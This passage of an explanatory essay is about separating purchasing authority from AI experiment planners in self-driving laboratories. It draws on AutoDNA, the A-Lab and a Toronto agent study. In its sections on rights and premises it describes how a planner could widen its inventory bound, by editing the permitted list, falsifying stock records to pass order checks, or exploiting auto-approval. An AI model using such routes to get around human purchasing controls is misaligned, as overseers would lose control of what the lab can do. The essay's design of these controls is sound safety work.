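# Separating purchasing authority from experimental planning in AI-run laboratories

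## How materials get into an AI-run laboratory

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the results guide the next choice. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists use these laboratories to test large numbers of recipes or conditions, often overnight. The AI system that chooses and designs the experiments is called the planner. Some planners are statistical programs that pick the next temperature or concentration to try. Many recent ones use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which can search the literature and write a whole procedure.

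The idea of an AI-run laboratory predates chatbots. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a history of the field, traces it to a "robot scientist" named Adam, whose designers described its closed loop in 2004 and reported its discoveries in 2009. Adam generated hypotheses about yeast metabolism and ran experiments to test them. Its successor, Eve, worked on early drug discovery. Eve used statistics and machine learning to select promising compounds from those the laboratory could already test, instead of screening them all.

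A planner specifies materials by name and quantity, but a robot needs the actual liquid or powder in the right rack. A laboratory's stock therefore limits what its planner can do (the inventory bound). Anyone who can change the stock can change that limit, so it matters who does the stocking.

### Two working laboratories

AutoDNA, built at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, runs experiments that make, copy and sequence DNA. *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026), a short account of the system in Japanese, reports that *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a preprint, describes how the system works.

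A user types a request in ordinary language, and six agents, each a program built on a language model, divide the work. An Experiment Planner drafts candidate procedures with help from a Literature Researcher. It checks each draft with a Reagent Manager, which keeps the inventory, and drops those that can't be done with the available reagents. A Program Developer turns the remaining procedures into code for the instruments, and a Hardware Executor schedules the code, runs it and reports the results. If the results fall short, a Hypothesis Proposer suggests what to change and the process repeats.

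The planner can draft whatever it finds in the literature, and the same software checks stock only afterwards.

For their largest test, Wu and colleagues had AutoDNA store a 46-byte quotation from Stephen Hawking as DNA and read it back. The system encoded the quotation as 78 short strands of eight nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA), synthesised and stored them, then sequenced and decoded them. The full cycle took 162.9 hours, nearly a week, and involved 9,365 hardware steps on 25 instruments, including robotic arms, pipettes, thermal cyclers, a centrifuge, a fluorometer and a sequencer. The researchers report no manual intervention "except for reagent replenishment".

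The *Nature* version describes a longer job, for which Nakamura reports 11,382 equipment operations and more than 20 kinds of instrument. At the preprint's pace of about 57 steps an hour, that many operations would take roughly 198 hours, if both versions count steps the same way. People still refilled the reagents and consumables and maintained the machines.

The A-Lab, run by the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, works with solids. Its robots mix starting powders, called precursors, heat the mixture in a furnace and examine the product with X-rays. The builders' 2023 *Nature* paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, distinguishes automation from autonomy, which it defines as the ability to interpret data and make decisions based on it. A later review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories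 for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days of continuous operation. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that the *Nature* paper received a correction after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

For supply, the size of a lab's stock matters more than the number of discoveries it makes. Berkeley Lab's *Meet the Autonomous Lab of the Future* (2023) describes the A-Lab's stock of about 200 precursors, which supplies eight furnaces and three robotic arms that could test 100 to 200 samples a day. *AlabOS* (2024), which describes the software that runs the A-Lab, lists 28 devices of 16 types, including the machinery that doses the powders.

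Scientific American reports that an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round of experiments, while people set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next. The article does not cover who chooses, orders or refills the 200 precursor powders. When one runs out, the robots halt and a graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message. The student can log in remotely, look through the cameras and try to fix the problem, but cannot refill a powder that way, so a person in the laboratory almost certainly does it. People probably also choose the powders, since they direct the research programme, but this is an inference that these accounts do not confirm.

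### One bottle, from shortage to use

A bottle of washing buffer, the liquid that rinses growing DNA strands between reactions in AutoDNA, passes through eight steps before it is used.

**A person or software identifies the need for a material.** Today, software often does this. In AutoDNA, the Reagent Manager tracks what is available, so a shortage can show up while the planner is still designing the experiment, whereas in the A-Lab it can show up when the run stops.

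The planner also creates much of the need for materials, even when it has no power to buy them. When Wu and colleagues asked AutoDNA to improve its DNA synthesis, the agents compared two washing buffers, added a surfactant, and raised the concentrations of the enzyme, its cofactor and the nucleotides. The yield per step rose from 93% to 98%, but the new recipe also used more of several reagents.

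AutoDNA's planner discards a procedure if its reagents are unavailable, and Wu and colleagues describe no way for the agents to request a material the laboratory has never held. People have to think of adding it themselves or notice which procedures the planner keeps discarding.

**Someone writes a requisition.** This is an internal request to buy that names the item, the quantity, the likely price and the account to be charged. It commits no money until somebody approves it.

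Neither the AutoDNA preprint nor Scientific American's report on the A-Lab describes who does what from this step through to delivery. The account of these four steps therefore describes how most universities and companies buy materials, and is not a finding about either laboratory. A researcher or laboratory manager usually writes the requisition, but software could easily fill in the same form from a stock record.

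**Someone approves it.** The approver is usually whoever is responsible for the budget, joined by a safety officer for some materials. A budget holder mostly checks whether the project can afford the material, so budget approval doesn't establish that the planner should have it. This gap is harmless for washing buffer, but it would matter for a material that made possible a kind of experiment nobody had considered.

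**The buyer issues a purchase order.** This document commits the buyer to the purchase. A purchasing office sends it to the supplier, or purchasing software does so once the purchase is approved. The laboratory can drop the purchase at no cost until the order goes out, after which the supplier will ship the item unless somebody cancels. Purchasing authority is the power to commit the laboratory to buying something, and whoever can cause a purchase order to go out has it, whatever their job title.

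When the supplier delivers the parcel, a person at a receiving desk or in the laboratory opens it and compares the contents with the order. This is the first chance anyone has to see what actually arrived.

**Someone enters the bottle in the stock record.** This step matters more than usual in a self-driving laboratory because the planner relies on the record and cannot check the shelf. AutoDNA's planner will keep rejecting procedures that need the bottle until someone enters it, and if someone enters a bottle that is not there, the planner will approve a procedure that the robots cannot finish. Wu and colleagues assign inventory management to the Reagent Manager, but they do not explain how new stock is added to the inventory or whether a person confirms the entry.

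**Someone loads the materials.** Laboratories provide direct evidence of this step. People refill AutoDNA's reagents, which Wu and colleagues describe as the only manual work in a run of nearly seven days. The job is not trivial, because making 78 strands of eight nucleotides takes 624 single-nucleotide additions if the robots build each strand separately, and the chemistry requires washing as well as enzyme and nucleotides.

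**The robots use the material.** From this step on, software acts alone. AutoDNA's pipettes and arms move the buffer according to code that another agent wrote. The A-Lab automatically recorded the weight of each precursor in *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a survey of reactions between pairs of powders. A program can subtract those weights from the opening stock to calculate what remains, which leads back to detecting the next shortage.

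Software is thus well established at both ends of the chain, and people clearly do the loading. The two laboratories' accounts leave out the steps that commit money and determine which materials enter the laboratory.

### Restocking by hand and deciding what to restock

It is tempting to read "people restock the supplies" as a safeguard. It may be nothing of the kind.

People control what an AI-run laboratory stocks by approving purchases, not by handling deliveries. Suppose a technician buys everything on the planner's weekly shopping list, unpacks it and loads the racks. The planner still decides what the laboratory stocks, and a robot could replace the technician without changing what the planner is able to do. In another laboratory, a robot unpacks, scans and shelves every delivery unaided, but a scientist controls the stock because nothing can reach the loading dock unless that named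 scientist has agreed to the material and the quantity.

Self-driving laboratories still involve a lot of manual technician work. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes a version of the A-Lab inside a nitrogen-filled glovebox, where machines dispense, mix, heat and grind the powders but a person seals samples under plastic film for the X-ray instrument. The sealing is a job that engineers have not automated yet, rather than a check on the planner, and the same may be true of refilling a reagent rack.

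A technician who opens every parcel may notice an odd one, but the value of this depends on whether the technician knows what the experiment is for and is free to refuse the material. Someone whose task is to keep a week-long run from stalling has good reason to load the rack without looking closely. A laboratory that wants technicians to catch suspicious materials has to make inspection part of their job.

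To decide what enters the laboratory, people would have to settle which materials the planner may use and how much of each the laboratory keeps before the order goes out. Small acts can count as deciding. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the team behind a GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo Bioworks gave the model access to new reagents.

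By this standard, the published record on AutoDNA shows who did the work but not who decided what to buy. The record on the A-Lab is a little clearer because it shows that people set the direction of research, but it doesn't connect that direction to the powder order. The most likely explanation for both gaps is that the scientists bought their supplies in the usual way and saw no reason to write about it. If so, people decide what these laboratories stock, and the planners have no purchasing authority.

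However, an arrangement that rests on habit can end without anyone choosing to end it. Suppose an engineer connects the stock record to a supplier's ordering software to keep runs from halting overnight. People would no longer decide what to buy, though they would still carry the boxes in and load the racks, and the laboratory would look much the same.

The obvious response is to deliberately withhold purchasing authority from the planner. This raises the questions of whether it keeps the stock within limits that people chose, and how many experiments then have to wait for materials or never run.

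## What an inventory bound limits

People who keep purchasing authority away from a planner want the laboratory's abilities to stay within a range they chose. To know whether this works, they need to define that range precisely enough that someone could check a delivery against it.

The types and amounts of material a laboratory holds limit what it can do, and this limit is the inventory bound. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, offers a way to make such limits exact. It represents the laboratory at any moment as a set of numbers for temperatures, pressures, equipment positions and the inventory of materials. Designers set conditions on those numbers, and the laboratory is within bounds while it meets all of them.

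An inventory bound on materials limits which kinds a laboratory can have, how much of each it holds at once, and how much of each it receives over time. Two conditions are enough to set all three limits. Let $s$ be the amount of a material on the premises and $r$ the total amount received since the start of some period, such as a year. People choose a cap $S$ on the stock and a cap $R$ on the total received, and require $s \le S$ and $r \le R$ for every material. Both caps are zero for anything that isn't on the permitted list.

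### Kinds, shelf and flow

The limit on the kinds of material is probably the one most people have in mind, and it is looser than it looks because the laboratory can make other materials from the ones on the list. In *Generate what you can make*, Hassen, Šícho and colleagues (2025) measured how much the size of a chemical stock matters, using software that works backwards from a target molecule to the available starting materials. The software found a complete route to around 60% of drug-like molecules with the 5,955 building blocks in their university's own collection, and to around 70% with 17.4 million commercial compounds. Routes from the small stock took two more reaction steps on average.

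These routes are computer-generated, and the team made and tested only three molecules this way. Their collection is also about 30 times the size of the A-Lab's 200 powders, so a shorter list would presumably give routes to fewer molecules. Even if a material is left off the list, the planner may be able to make it from what is there. Whoever draws up the list therefore has to consider what the materials can produce together, which is much harder than judging them one at a time.

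A short inventory can still allow many experiments. Scientific American reports that in the GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo Bioworks, the system tested more than 36,000 unique reaction compositions in two months. Twenty reagents, each at one of five concentrations, would allow about 95 trillion mixtures, too many for anyone to review in advance.

An inventory bound matters more as planners gain freedom. Wu and colleagues write that earlier systems searched a predefined range of options, whereas AutoDNA's agents construct their own range as they go. In a laboratory like that, the stock is one of the few limits on the experiments that people can still set before the work begins.

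An inventory bound limits how much of a material a laboratory holds at one time, but not how much it acquires over time. Suppose a laboratory may never hold more than 500 mL of some reagent, and each week the robots use 400 mL and someone replaces it. An inspector would never find more than 500 mL on the shelf, yet the laboratory would receive 20.8 litres over 52 weeks, more than 40 times the cap.

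A shelf limit caps how much the laboratory can hold at once, so the yearly total still depends on how often the shelf is refilled. If the laboratory can empty and refill a 500 mL shelf once a week, up to 26 litres can arrive in a year. With daily refills, up to 182.5 litres can arrive. A flow limit of 5 litres a year would stop 400 mL refills after the twelfth, because the thirteenth would bring the total to 5.2 litres.

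The shelf limit caps what one run can consume before anyone restocks, and what can spill, burn or go missing at once. The flow limit caps the total that runs can consume over a year. Products can still accumulate while the reagent shelf stays within its limit. If the robots turn 400 mL of reagent into a useful product every week and it stays in the freezer, the laboratory ends the year holding the product of 20.8 litres of reagent. A shelf limit therefore has to cover what the laboratory makes as well as what it buys.

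US chemical reporting law uses both measures. EPA's *Summary of EPCRA regulations and stakeholder responsibilities* (2022), a guide from the federal environmental regulator, says a site must report its inventory of an extremely hazardous substance if it reaches 500 pounds, or a lower figure specific to the substance, at any moment. A separate duty to report on toxic chemicals starts at 25,000 pounds manufactured or processed in a calendar year. In one worked case, EPA considered a factory that ran certain batches three or four times a year, during which an intermediate product exceeded 10,000 pounds for about half a day. The law sets no minimum period for inventory, so half a day above the threshold is enough to require a report. These rules don't limit quantities, and their thresholds are far beyond a laboratory's scale, but they show that a regulator can count a substance that a site makes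 and soon uses up.

### Fixed lists and growing lists

People may revise a fixed list between campaigns, but nobody adds a material while one is running. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) describes a campaign of roughly this kind. An AI agent proposed testing oxidants that the laboratory already had, and chemists reviewed the design. People then prepared one plate of 28 samples, with six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. The agent chose the order of measurements and which ones to repeat, but it could not make more samples.

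With a growing list, the planner or a scientist proposes a new material during the campaign, and the planner can use it once a person approves it. For example, the Ginkgo team decided to give GPT-5 access to new reagents.

The difference determines what "preserving the bound" can mean. *Safe-SDL* borrows forward invariance from control theory, which means that a system that starts inside its permitted region always stays there. With a fixed list, a laboratory can achieve this for purchased materials by checking each order before it goes out. For an order of quantity $q$, the check adds $q$ and anything already on order to the current stock, and confirms that the total does not exceed $S$. It then adds the same amounts to the year's receipts and confirms that the total does not exceed $R$. Using a material only lowers the stock, so if the laboratory starts within its caps and every delivery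 matches an order that passed the check, no sequence of orders can take it outside them.

If the inventory list can grow, the limits it places on the laboratory change with it. The laboratory always complies with the current list, but after enough approvals that list could contain anything. People can preserve only the rule for changing the list, which guarantees only that a person agreed to each change. This guarantee is useful because a person can refuse, but it gives little basis for predicting what the laboratory will be able to do by the end of the year.

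Approving materials one at a time also hides how quickly the number of possible combinations grows. Two hundred powders can form 19,900 different pairs. Adding 20 more lengthens the list by 10% but increases the number of pairs by 21%, to 24,090. The person who approves the last powder sees a request for one material, but that material adds 219 possible pairs.

Fixed limits may affect how a planner searches as well as what it can reach. When Liu and colleagues replayed their stored measurements under different limits, the agent typically found the best sample at around its seventh measurement. But when the limit allowed it to measure the whole plate, it worked through the samples in order and reached the best one at the twenty-first. This is at most a hint that a planner with a smaller stock of materials might choose its experiments more carefully, because they ran the generous limit only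 once and it applied to measurements, not materials.

### Telling a refill from something new

A laboratory that approves refills more easily than new materials must be able to tell the two apart. Chemical plants face the same problem with repairs and changes of material. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the US workplace safety rule for such plants, uses the term "replacement in kind" for a replacement that "satisfies the design specification". Plants must formally review other changes before making them. The rule also requires a plant to record its maximum intended inventory, which is a written shelf limit.

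Applied to a laboratory, the rule would class a purchase as replenishment if it meets the specification on the permitted list, and as an addition if it doesn't. The classification then depends on how well the specification is written. If the entry is "washing buffer", almost any buffer qualifies. Even a good specification may not be enough. According to guidance from the insurer AXA XL, recognising a replacement in kind also takes knowledge of "unstated but related factors", and so requires judgement.

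Caps on dissolved substances should be in grams or moles, because a cap in millilitres would allow a 500 mL bottle of the same reagent at ten times the concentration, which contains ten times as much of the active substance. The stronger solution also makes new experiments possible. Robots can easily dilute a solution but usually have no simple way to concentrate one, so the strongest bottle on the shelf sets the highest concentration the planner can use. A higher concentration is therefore an addition to the inventory.

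A larger pack of an identical material is clearly replenishment, but a 2.5-litre bottle exceeds a 500 mL shelf limit on arrival, so the buyer has to find a smaller size or ask for a higher limit.

Software can't reliably settle such cases by comparing product numbers, because the numbering rules follow package quantity more closely than formulation. GS1's *Declared net content*, part of the standard behind barcode numbers, requires a new number for any change in the declared quantity. A changed recipe often doesn't need one, because GS1's *Declared formulation or functionality* requires a new number only if the change affects information that the law requires on the packaging and the brand owner expects buyers to distinguish the two versions. Software that compared these numbers would block a larger bottle of the same buffer and could accept a reformulated buffer without flagging the change.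 Laboratory suppliers' own catalogue numbers may follow other rules, so a laboratory would need to find out what a change of number means for each supplier.

A supplier that runs out of an item may offer a substitute. Software can compare chemical structures instead of product numbers. *LLM-Guided Dynamic Action Spaces for Synthesizable Molecular Optimization* (2026) describes a molecule-design program that accepts an ingredient only if its structure exactly matches an entry in one commercial catalogue. Between 66% and 76% of the distinct ingredients proposed by the program's language model passed. Exact matching misses close analogues, salt forms and versions from other suppliers, so it rejects some usable ingredients.

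For a permitted list, wrongly rejecting a salt form of a listed chemical is better than wrongly accepting a different product, because a person can review the rejection and approve the purchase. A wrong acceptance is harder to catch, since two products can contain the same molecule but differ in purity or solvent, and comparing structures will not reveal the difference. A substitute should count as an addition unless the list already names it as an acceptable alternative.

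Suppliers often sell kits of ready-made solutions whose formulas are trade secrets, so the buyer may not know what is in them. A laboratory can list a kit by name, but it then accepts whatever the supplier puts in the box, including after a reformulation. Sometimes a safety data sheet gives a range for a hazardous ingredient. Trinity Consultants' *Must read tips for your TRI reporting*, a guide to US toxic-chemical reports, explains that if the range runs from 0% to some maximum, the site must count the maximum. A laboratory could apply the same rule to its caps, so that 100 grams of a mixture with 0 to 30% of a capped ingredient would use up 30 grams of the allowance. This doesn't help with ingredients the supplier never mentions. If a kit's unknown contents matter, the kit can't satisfy a specification, so each new version needs a new decision.

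An ordinary inventory list can't limit which DNA sequences a laboratory orders. A supplier offers custom DNA as one catalogue entry, and the customer types in the sequence. Each position can hold any of four letters, so a strand of only 20 letters has about 1.1 trillion possible versions. If the laboratory lists only "custom DNA", every later sequence counts as a refill. To limit the kinds of DNA ordered, the list has to specify individual sequences, or a class of sequences that a person has defined and a program can check. Any sequence outside the list is then an addition.

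The problem is harder with AutoDNA, whose instruments build strands from a stock of four nucleotides, adding one letter per cycle. The sequence is chosen in software and never appears on an order. Refilling the nucleotides counts as replenishment, yet the same four bottles supply every sequence the machine can build. If every step reached the 97.7% average yield that Wu and colleagues measured, about 83% of eight-letter strands would come out complete, but only about 10% of 100-letter strands. The chemistry therefore limits the length of the strands but not the order of their letters. Purchasing controls can't restrict which sequences are made, so a laboratory that wants to do so has to check the designs themselves.

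### The argument in four premises

With these definitions, the case for withholding purchasing authority from the planner rests on four premises:

1. The planner cannot order materials or authorise their purchase.
2. Everything enters the laboratory by the controlled route.
3. Replenishment brings only listed materials, in permitted amounts.
4. Sign-off admits only what a person has independently judged acceptable.

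If all four premises are true, the planner cannot widen the bound by itself, and everything that enters the laboratory was either within the original bound or acceptable to a person who judged it independently. With a fixed list, the fourth premise is unnecessary because there are no additions to sign off, and the other three support the stronger conclusion that the laboratory stays within its original bound.

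Even if a premise of the argument is false, a laboratory may stay within its bound through habit, as AutoDNA and the A-Lab probably do. But the argument then gives no reason to expect this to continue.

Without premise 1, the planner sets its own bound, limited only by the laboratory's money and what suppliers will sell. Even without access to an ordering page, it may be able to cause a purchase if its forecasts feed an automatic reorder rule.

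A failure of premise 2 is easy to overlook because the purchasing controls can still work perfectly. For example, a visitor may bring a sample, a neighbouring group may lend a bottle, or someone may find reagents left over from an old project. Once anyone enters the material in the stock record and loads it, the planner can use it. The automatic correction that *Safe-SDL* proposes would not help, because it adjusts the AI system's commands, and people brought in the material without one.

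Liu and colleagues document a bypass of this sort, though their limit was on measurements. A researcher approved a campaign of up to 20 measurements and about 20 minutes later asked for every sample to be measured, which required a limit of 30. The interface could not amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was entered in the campaign record without going through the approval step. The software checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 requests to use its tools, and the agent never exceeded its limit. The campaign used exactly 20 measurements, so the original limit would have been enough. The instrument also ran 12 measurements outside the campaign, most of them before the campaign was approved. These did not count towards any limit.

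Nobody there was trying to evade anything. A permitted list is usually a database record too, so anyone who can edit the database can add a material without sign-off, perhaps for an equally good reason.

If premise 3 fails, the contents of the shelf change while the list stays the same. The failure may affect only one limit. An oversized pack breaks a limit on amounts but not the limit on kinds, while a reformulated kit can introduce a new kind of material without exceeding the limit on amounts. The 500 mL example involves a different mistake. Every refill there is of a listed material in a permitted amount, so the premise is true. If people cared about the yearly total, they wrote down the wrong limit, and purchasing controls won't enforce a yearly limit unless someone sets one.

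Premise 4 depends on the approver judging independently. If the approver knows nothing about a requested material except the planner's explanation of why it is needed, approval adds only a signature and a delay. The list then grows in whatever direction the planner chooses, even though the planner orders nothing itself and every purchase follows the proper procedure. An approver who judges independently can still be wrong, but the mistake is then a person's and the planner has not chosen the outcome.

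## Separating the right to plan from the right to buy

A clerk who can both approve an invoice and pay it can take money without anyone else noticing. Accountants guard against this with separation of duties, dividing a transaction so that no single person or system can both start and complete it. The first premise of the argument is that the planner cannot order materials or authorise their purchase, which is the same precaution applied to software.

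### From safe-deposit boxes to stock lists

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder applied the idea to computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which set out eight principles for controlling access. One of them, separation of privilege, is that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one, because different people, organisations or programs can keep the keys. No single accident, deception or breach of trust is then enough to open it. Banks use this method for safe-deposit boxes. In an AI-run laboratory, accidents matter as much as theft, because a planner can ask for the wrong material without bad intent.

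Two more of the principles fit a laboratory's stock closely. "Fail-safe defaults" means denying access unless it is explicitly permitted. If a laboratory leaves something off the list of what its planner may use, the planner is refused and somebody soon notices. If the list instead covers what the planner may not use, an omission lets the planner get the material, and nothing draws attention to the mistake. "Complete mediation" means checking every access to every object, which for a laboratory includes every way of obtaining material, even those that don't look like purchases.

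In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney brought the accountants' separation of duties into computer security. They argued that most businesses care more about keeping their records correct than about keeping them secret. One of their examples was a purchase, in which different people authorise the order, record the arrival of the goods, record the invoice and authorise payment. A laboratory's stock list is the kind of record they had in mind. *Commercial Security*, an account of their argument, points out that a company can check such a list against a count of the stock. Somebody has to look at the shelf to do this, because software can keep a list consistent with itself even when the list is wrong.

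NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* covers a three-day meeting that computer-security specialists held in October 1987 to discuss Clark and Wilson's paper. A system can separate duties without following Clark and Wilson's design. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, examined a widely used commercial product that did so for financial transactions but met neither Clark and Wilson's rules nor the US government's criteria for secure computers. They also gave an example of "dynamic" separation, in which the steps open to a person depend on what that person has already done. Under such a rule, any of four researchers could approve an order as long as a different one had requested it. That would suit a small laboratory, which doesn't have enough people to assign each step permanently to someone different.

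GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, sets the current internal control standard for federal agencies in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), known as the Green Book, which took effect with fiscal year 2026. GAO tells managers to consider separating authority over a transaction, custody of the goods and the accounting for them. Where an agency has too few staff to separate these duties, managers must design another control. NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, lists separation of duties as control AC-5.

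GAO also warns that separation cannot absolutely prevent abuse, because two employees may collude. The problem is worse with software, because two programs can fail together without colluding. AutoDNA's planner and its Reagent Manager are both built on language models. If a laboratory let one such agent approve another's purchases, the roles would be separate on paper, but both agents might run on the same model, read the same documents and make the same mistake. A person is a better second check, as is a simple program that compares each order with a list.

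### Six rights

The categories of authority, custody and accounting are too broad for deciding what a planner's login should allow. Purchasing authority and the jobs around it can be divided into six rights.

| Right | What the holder can do | What happens if the planner has it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Ask for a material | The planner influences what people consider, but nothing arrives until someone approves it |
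| Approve | Turn a request into a permitted purchase | The planner has purchasing authority, whoever sends the order |
| Pay | Send the purchase order and settle the bill | Very little, if payment works only for approved requests; otherwise the planner can buy anything the money covers |
| Receive | Accept a delivery and compare it with the order | The planner can let in a wrong or extra item |
| Edit the stock record | Change what the laboratory appears to hold | The planner can make a full shelf look empty and so trigger replenishment |
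| Edit the permitted list | Change which materials, specifications and caps count as permitted | The planner sets the bound |

Payment may be the purchasing step that matters least for the inventory bound, because a planner that can pay only for what people have already approved is just carrying out their decisions. Organisations tend to guard this step most closely because it is when the money leaves.

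A planner that can edit the list of permitted materials can choose what the laboratory stocks, even if it cannot place orders or make payments. Suppose a laboratory gives its planner no payment card or supplier login, and its purchasing software orders any listed material that runs low. An engineer has let the planner edit the list so that it can correct misspelt names. If the planner adds a material that the laboratory has never held, with a current stock of zero, the purchasing software will order it.

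Smaller edits can have the same effect. The planner could delete the concentration from a specification, raise a cap, or name a second product as an acceptable substitute. None of these would look like a new material to someone scanning the list.

Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated the general problem with a user named O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara can get access to a file, someone has to check whether he has permission now, whether he can change the file's permissions, whether he can change who may change them, and so on. A laboratory should trace control of its permitted list in the same way, through whoever can edit the list, whoever can grant that right and whoever administers the database, until every branch ends with a person. The first premise therefore has to cover edits to the list and its caps as well as orders. Otherwise, it can be true even when the planner sets the bound.

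Being able to edit the stock record gives less control over purchasing, and only over amounts. Suppose the shelf limit is 500 mL and the shelf already holds a full 500 mL bottle. If the planner can change the recorded stock to 100 mL, an order for another 400 mL passes the check, because 100 + 400 = 500. The shelf then holds 900 mL. The planner can repeat this until it reaches the yearly cap. With a cap of 5 litres, twelve such orders get through, and the shelf could reach 5.3 litres if the robots used none of it. Editing the stock record doesn't get around the yearly cap, because the cap depends on receipts, which someone else records at the door.

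A false inventory entry can be accidental. If a dispensing robot jams halfway through a job and the planner still subtracts the full amount, the record shows less stock than the shelf holds, and the laboratory buys too much.

The simplest remedy is to let the planner read the stock record but not write to it. Balances and pumps can record what leaves the shelf, the person who receives deliveries can record what arrives, and someone can count the bottles from time to time. Read-only access is enough for planning. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that sets up its own laboratory workflows. Before a synthesis, it made read-only queries to check which pipettes it had and how many tips were left, then fitted the requested chemistry to what it found. The stock it checked was tips, but a reagent record could work the same way.

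A planner therefore needs to see the stock and, at most, propose purchases. People can hand over payment and even receiving without losing the bound, as long as somebody else matches each delivery to an approved order, but they have to keep control of approval and the permitted list.

### No channel, proposals, or orders within limits

A planner with no channel to purchasing has to design experiments around the materials in stock and can't request more. This arrangement is the easiest to verify because there is no connection to inspect. A statistical planner that only chooses temperatures and concentrations loses nothing, since it can't name a new material anyway. A planner built on a language model loses some options because it has to drop any procedure that needs a missing ingredient, as AutoDNA's planner does. A scientist could review a list of the discarded designs every month, but if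 people act on that list, it effectively becomes a channel for proposing purchases.

Even without a purchasing channel, the planner affects how much people have to buy through its choice of recipes, and only a cap on the yearly total limits this.

In a proposals-only arrangement, the planner drafts a requisition and a person decides whether to approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this kind of step a "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. The planner still has no purchasing authority, so the first premise holds. However, new materials can now reach the list at the planner's suggestion, so the bound depends on the judgement of whoever reads the requests.

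This arrangement can also loosen without anybody deciding to loosen it. If the purchasing software approves small requests automatically, or treats a request as approved when nobody answers within three days, the planner can place those orders itself. It then has purchasing authority within limits that people chose for office convenience.

Some laboratories may prefer to give the planner purchasing authority openly. People would fix the list and the caps, and the planner would order whatever it wanted within them. This breaks the first premise as worded, but the guarantee for a fixed list still holds if a separate program checks every order and the planner can change neither the program nor the limits. The premise is therefore stricter than a fixed list requires. The planner only needs to be unable to buy anything outside limits that people set.

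A laboratory that lets a planner order materials gives up the slack between its stock and its caps. When people do the buying, stocks of most materials stay far below their caps, because nobody orders 500 grams of a powder that the robots use by the gram. A planner could fill every cap at once, which for 200 powders capped at 500 grams each would be 100 kilograms. A list written for human buyers needs lower caps, or a cap on the total, before a planner starts ordering from it.

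The arrangements also differ in how often a person has to make the right decision. A person has to judge every purchase the planner proposes, but if the planner can place orders within limits, a person only has to judge the limits once, when approving them, and software then has to check each order against them.

### One approval in Toronto

Liu and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, published a test of that last design in November 2026, with measurements in place of materials. Their agent used an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample and identifies them partly by mass. Before the campaign, the agent drafted its own limits from the researcher's requirements. The researcher then gave a single approval to a card listing the objective, measurement method, injection volume, permitted samples and maximum number of measurements. A separate switch let the agent act, and after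 that it needed no sign-off for individual measurements.

Every request went through a series of software checks, some on the laboratory's server and some on the computer that controls the instrument. The language model had no part in these checks. The longest period without a message from the researcher lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 samples and analysed 16 results.

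The checks refused or deferred 12 requests. Nine never left the server, and the instrument's computer turned away the other three. Six were repeats, either an identical call or a sample already in the queue. Three came when another session was using the instrument or its queue was full. Twice the agent tried to start a campaign that already existed, which would have given one experiment two sets of limits. Once it tried to run a sample before the researcher had switched it on. After that refusal, the agent posted the request in the project's chat room and waited.

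Most of this is routine coordination. None of the 12 refusals stopped an unapproved method, an unlisted sample or a measurement over the limit, because the agent never tried any of these. No one used the emergency stop during the physical campaign either. The campaign is good evidence that an agent can work through a night with one approval and a set of automatic checks, but it provides much less evidence about an agent that tries to exceed its limits.

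A person rather than the agent bypassed the limit when the researcher's increase from 20 to 30 went into the campaign record without going through the approval step. According to the design, the agent could not have made this change, but a person with access to the record could.

The interface had no button for amending an approved campaign, and adding one is the obvious fix. Saltzer and Schroeder included ease of use among their principles because people apply a protection correctly only when it is easy to apply. If amending the permitted list takes a week through the proper process and a minute in the database, a laboratory should expect people to edit the database directly.

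Bai and colleagues used a stricter method. After the protocol passed review, their system recorded a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The software in front of the equipment was set to reject any version with a different hash. A laboratory could protect its permitted list in the same way, so that purchasing stops if the list no longer matches the approved version. Someone would still have the right to register a new hash, but guarding that one right is easier than guarding every field in a database.

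The Toronto limit also had a gap that would matter more in purchasing. It did not count the measurements that the agent had submitted through a separate function for single runs before the approval. Nobody broke a rule, but the limit did not cap the total number of measurements. A yearly limit on a reagent would fail in the same way if it counted purchase orders but not purchases on a department card.

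### What the size of the allowance did to the search

In the physical campaign the agent measured every sample, which revealed little about how well it chooses. Liu and colleagues therefore replayed the stored data. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 picked samples from the same plate of 28 under nine limits, and a simulator returned the results that the real instrument had recorded. They ran 23 replays, three at each limit except 20 and 28, which had one each.

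The agent never found the best sample with one or two measurements. It found the sample in two out of three replays with four measurements, and in every replay with eight or more. A random choice of eight samples would include the best one 29% of the time. With 12 or more measurements, the agent also ranked all six oxidant systems correctly.

The agent typically needed about seven measurements to reach the best sample, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It worked through the whole plate in sequence in only one replay. Based on that replay, Liu and colleagues suggest that the limit affects how the agent searches as well as when it stops, and that people should consider this when setting it, though they say the finding needs repeating. They did not compare the agent with a good statistical planner, which might have done as well.

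The study dealt with control over measurements, not materials. A measurement ends when the instrument finishes, but a purchased material stays in the laboratory and can be combined with anything bought later. The study's division of rights is still relevant to purchasing, as are the points where it failed.

### Materials that arrive without an order

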